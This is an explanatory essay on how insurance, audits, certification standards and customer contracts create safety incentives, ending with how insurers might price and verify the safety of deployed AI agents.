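An insurer can't find out whether a control reduces claims unless it knows which customers actually have it. Panda and colleagues interviewed nine UK underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price. Eight relied on forms that applicants filled in, three used external audits and one used on-site audits.

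Competition between insurers keeps application forms short. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) describes a focus group of 12 insurance professionals, who said that small companies see detailed questions as an obstacle to buying a policy. Large companies, whose policies are worth more effort, may have to present their security in meetings. The forms can also lead honest applicants to give misleading answers. If a form asks whether a company tests its defences quarterly, a company that tests monthly may feel it has to answer no. Companies that both answer yes can also have different levels of protection. In Meyer and colleagues' data, text-message codes failed in 1.66% of attacks and a dedicated app in just under 1%, but both count as multi-factor authentication.

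An insurer can check the answers after a claim and refuse to pay if they were false. Panda and colleagues model this as a game. A company that lacks a control gains the discount by lying, but loses its cover if it has a breach and the insurer audits the claim. For a company that cares only about average costs, lying pays if

discount > probability of a breach × probability of an audit × covered loss.

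Suppose the retailer lacks the package, has a 4% chance of a leak and has insured its $8 million share. Lying to get a $60,000 discount pays unless the insurer audits at least 19% of such claims. If an audit costs $100,000, the insurer gains from auditing when more than 1.25% of claimants with discounts have lied. If everyone were honest, the insurer would stop auditing and lying would pay again, so some lying persists. Audits are harder to justify for smaller claims. A $20,000 audit of a $100,000 claim pays only if more than a fifth of claimants have lied.

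A single insurer can learn little from its customers' answers, even when they are accurate. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, half of whom have a control that cuts claims by a third. In a typical year it might receive 30 claims from companies without the control and 20 from companies with it. Even if the control had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one year in six. If ten such insurers pooled their records, they would see about 300 claims against 200, which would leave little doubt that the groups differ. But cyber insurers long kept their data to themselves, hoping for an advantage in pricing, and major ones formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021.

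Anaesthesia in the US is a more encouraging case. Malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began analysing pooled claims to find out what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues consider the programme a major cause, though other improvements in medicine probably contributed.

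### A minimum level of care

Trout argues that even an insurer that knew exactly which controls work might not want its customers to take as much care as would be best for society. The argument concerns liability insurance under a negligence rule, where courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A company that meets the industry's usual standard owes little, so the insurer gains by bringing careless customers up to that standard. But if the insurer helped some customers go well beyond the standard, the standard might rise, and its other customers would become easier to sue.

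Suppose most retailers spend $69,000 on safety. An insurer would press a retailer that spends nothing to match them, but would not want $196,000, the best level for society, to become the norm. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for harm however much the retailer had spent on safety, so it would gain from preventing more of it.

The argument applies most clearly to an insurer with a monopoly. An insurer with many competitors has little influence on the industry's standard, but it has a different reason to avoid spending on safety. Once it has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium and benefit from the reduced risk. Trout also notes that insurers may welcome higher standards if these make losses more predictable.

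Liability insurers can save money without reducing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging findings about breaches. This lowers the cost of claims but makes it harder to learn from the breaches.

In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, covering frequent, minor pollution had a weak benefit at best and sometimes made companies less careful. Covering disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce harm. Insurers put more effort into a few large risks than into many small ones, so they may do more to prevent a $20 million leak than 40,000 wrong refunds.

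Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did not fund this research. The company has a more direct interest in the 2026 report, which discusses AIUC's own safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The report's other authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon.

### Insurance for AI losses

Most insurance for AI errors is unintended. Older policies for cyber incidents, professional mistakes and general liability don't mention AI, but many would pay if an AI agent caused a loss they cover. Trout and colleagues call this silent coverage and cite an estimate that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Since insurers haven't priced the risk, a retailer pays the same premium whether or not it tests its agent. This is much like the flat premium that led the retailer to cut its safety budget to zero.

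Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover, and several large insurers have filed their own exclusions. With an exclusion, the retailer bears its own losses again, so its best budget rises back to $69,000. But customers with a claim may be worse off, because the retailer might be unable to pay them without insurance.

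A few specialist insurers offer policies that explicitly cover AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, often narrow and in short supply. They propose that insurers set the price from tests of the agent itself, because loss records become outdated too quickly. In simplified form, their formula is

premium = (severity × probability × usage × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

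Attack tests help estimate how severe a failure could be, and tests on ordinary tasks estimate how often failures happen. The adjustments account for the agent's safeguards, the industry and the chance that many customers will have losses at once.

Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million conversations a year, each error leads to a $20 claim, and the insurer wants a 20% margin. The insurer charges for the highest error rate that the retailer's test can't rule out. If a 300-case test finds no errors, that rate is 1% and the premium is $250,000. If a 3,000-case test finds none, the rate is 0.1% and the premium is $25,000. The longer test costs about $19,000 more and saves $225,000, so the retailer has a strong reason to run it. But it also has a reason to choose easy test cases, so the insurer would have to select the cases or hire someone else to do it.

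The retailer could also pass the test and then switch to a cheaper model. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the tests, for example every quarter, and getting data on usage and safeguards from model providers. Car insurance offers some evidence that monitoring changes behaviour. In a US study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer.

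For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying AI model. Three providers supply over 80% of the market, so one defect could lead to claims from thousands of companies at once. A policy with this exclusion would cover mistakes in the retailer's own set-up, over which it has the most control. The retailer would still bear losses from the model's errors, which it can reduce only by adding safeguards or choosing another model. It would also need detailed logs to show which kind of error had occurred.

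### What certificates verify

An insurer or customer that can't inspect an agent may ask for a certificate instead. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks, partly by how they deal with hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up:

| Standard or framework | What it asks for | Certificate | Minimum test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | A documented process for testing the system | Yes | No |
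| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary steps to measure and reduce false statements | No | No |
| STAR for AI | Checks for invalid outputs in general | Yes | No |
| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards and tests by a third party | Yes | Yes |

ISO 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, mainly covers how a company manages AI. A retailer could meet it by documenting and following a testing process, even if its AI agent still quoted wrong refund terms fairly often. The certificate would show that someone at the company is responsible for testing, which many companies can't assume is the case.

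AIUC-1 provides more information about the agent because it requires passing scores in tests that a third party repeats every quarter. It is also more burdensome and changes more often. Trout and colleagues say they compared all four standards on the same dimensions, and they disclose their conflict of interest. Still, a company with a commercial stake in one standard is a poor judge of which one buyers should demand.

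The company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. Trout and colleagues report that by some estimates over 500 firms sell AI assurance services in the UK, and that the national accreditation body has accredited few if any of them. They argue that insurers would be stricter because an insurer pays when an audit misses something. That is plausible if the insurer chooses the auditor and keeps much of the risk. A company that earned most of its money from certificates would have an incentive to be lenient, even if it also sold insurance.

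No study cited here measures whether any of these certificates makes companies' AI safer. Comparing certified companies with others wouldn't show this, since careful companies are probably more likely to apply. A certifier with a waiting list could admit applicants in random order and test all their agents after six months. If the certified companies' agents made fewer errors than the agents of companies still waiting, certification probably changed what the companies did.

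Electrical safety has the longest record. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and many retailers and wholesale buyers came to require its mark, though no law did. Some of its standards later entered building codes. After US codes began to require a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs, home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Newer wiring and appliances may explain part of the fall, and by then the standard was legally required.

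### Customers' contract terms

Large customers can require a safety measure directly. Suppose a company runs customer-service agents for banks and has the same costs and losses as the retailer. If a bank makes the $250,000 package a condition of its contract, the company will buy it as long as the contract brings in more than $50,000 a year in profit. The package then protects the company's other customers too, at no cost to them.

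The bank could instead require the company by contract to cover the bank's losses. If half of the harm to others falls on banks with such contracts, the company's share of the total harm rises from 40% to 70%, and its best safety budget rises from $69,000 to about $140,000. The remaining 30% falls on people who have no contract with the company, such as bank customers whose addresses leak. A bank has little reason to negotiate on their behalf unless it expects to be blamed.

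Contracts can also reduce a vendor's incentive to take care. For example, Rite Aid's first facial-recognition vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. And most businesses in the UK government's survey didn't review their suppliers' security.

Some customers require a supplier to have insurance and leave the insurer to decide which safeguards are necessary. Customers then don't need to understand AI safety themselves, but this works only if the insurer checks more than a form.

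Governments are large customers too, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they recognise private standards in their purchasing rules. Such a rule would affect only companies that earn enough from government contracts to justify the cost, and it would verify only what the standard covers. Requiring ISO 42001, for example, would show that suppliers have documented processes, but not how often their agents make errors. A government could check that by requiring an error rate below 0.1% on its own test cases. This would cost more to verify, and small suppliers might find it too expensive to bid unless the government paid for the test.

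### What buyers of AI agents can see

There is little public information about the safety of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including 13 for business workflows, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers recorded 45 items per agent from public sources and correspondence with the developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety items, and 227 of all 1,350 items were blank. If both counts use the same definition, 56% of the safety information was missing, compared with about 8% of everything else.

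Only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Many developers build agents on another company's model, and tests of that model don't show what happens once the agent can open files or send payments. Staufer and colleagues therefore recorded features of the agent rather than those of the underlying model.

The index covers only what developers disclose, so a blank doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% responded in some form, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Developers with good results seem to have a strong reason to publish them, because buyers can't reward safety they can't see, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. But publishing a test can also help a competitor or someone who sues, so a developer may prefer to show it only to customers who insist.

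A bank about to sign a large contract can insist that the developer provide an evaluation of the agent, but a small retailer usually has to accept the standard terms. If the developer has published no evaluation, the retailer must either pay for its own test or buy the agent without one.
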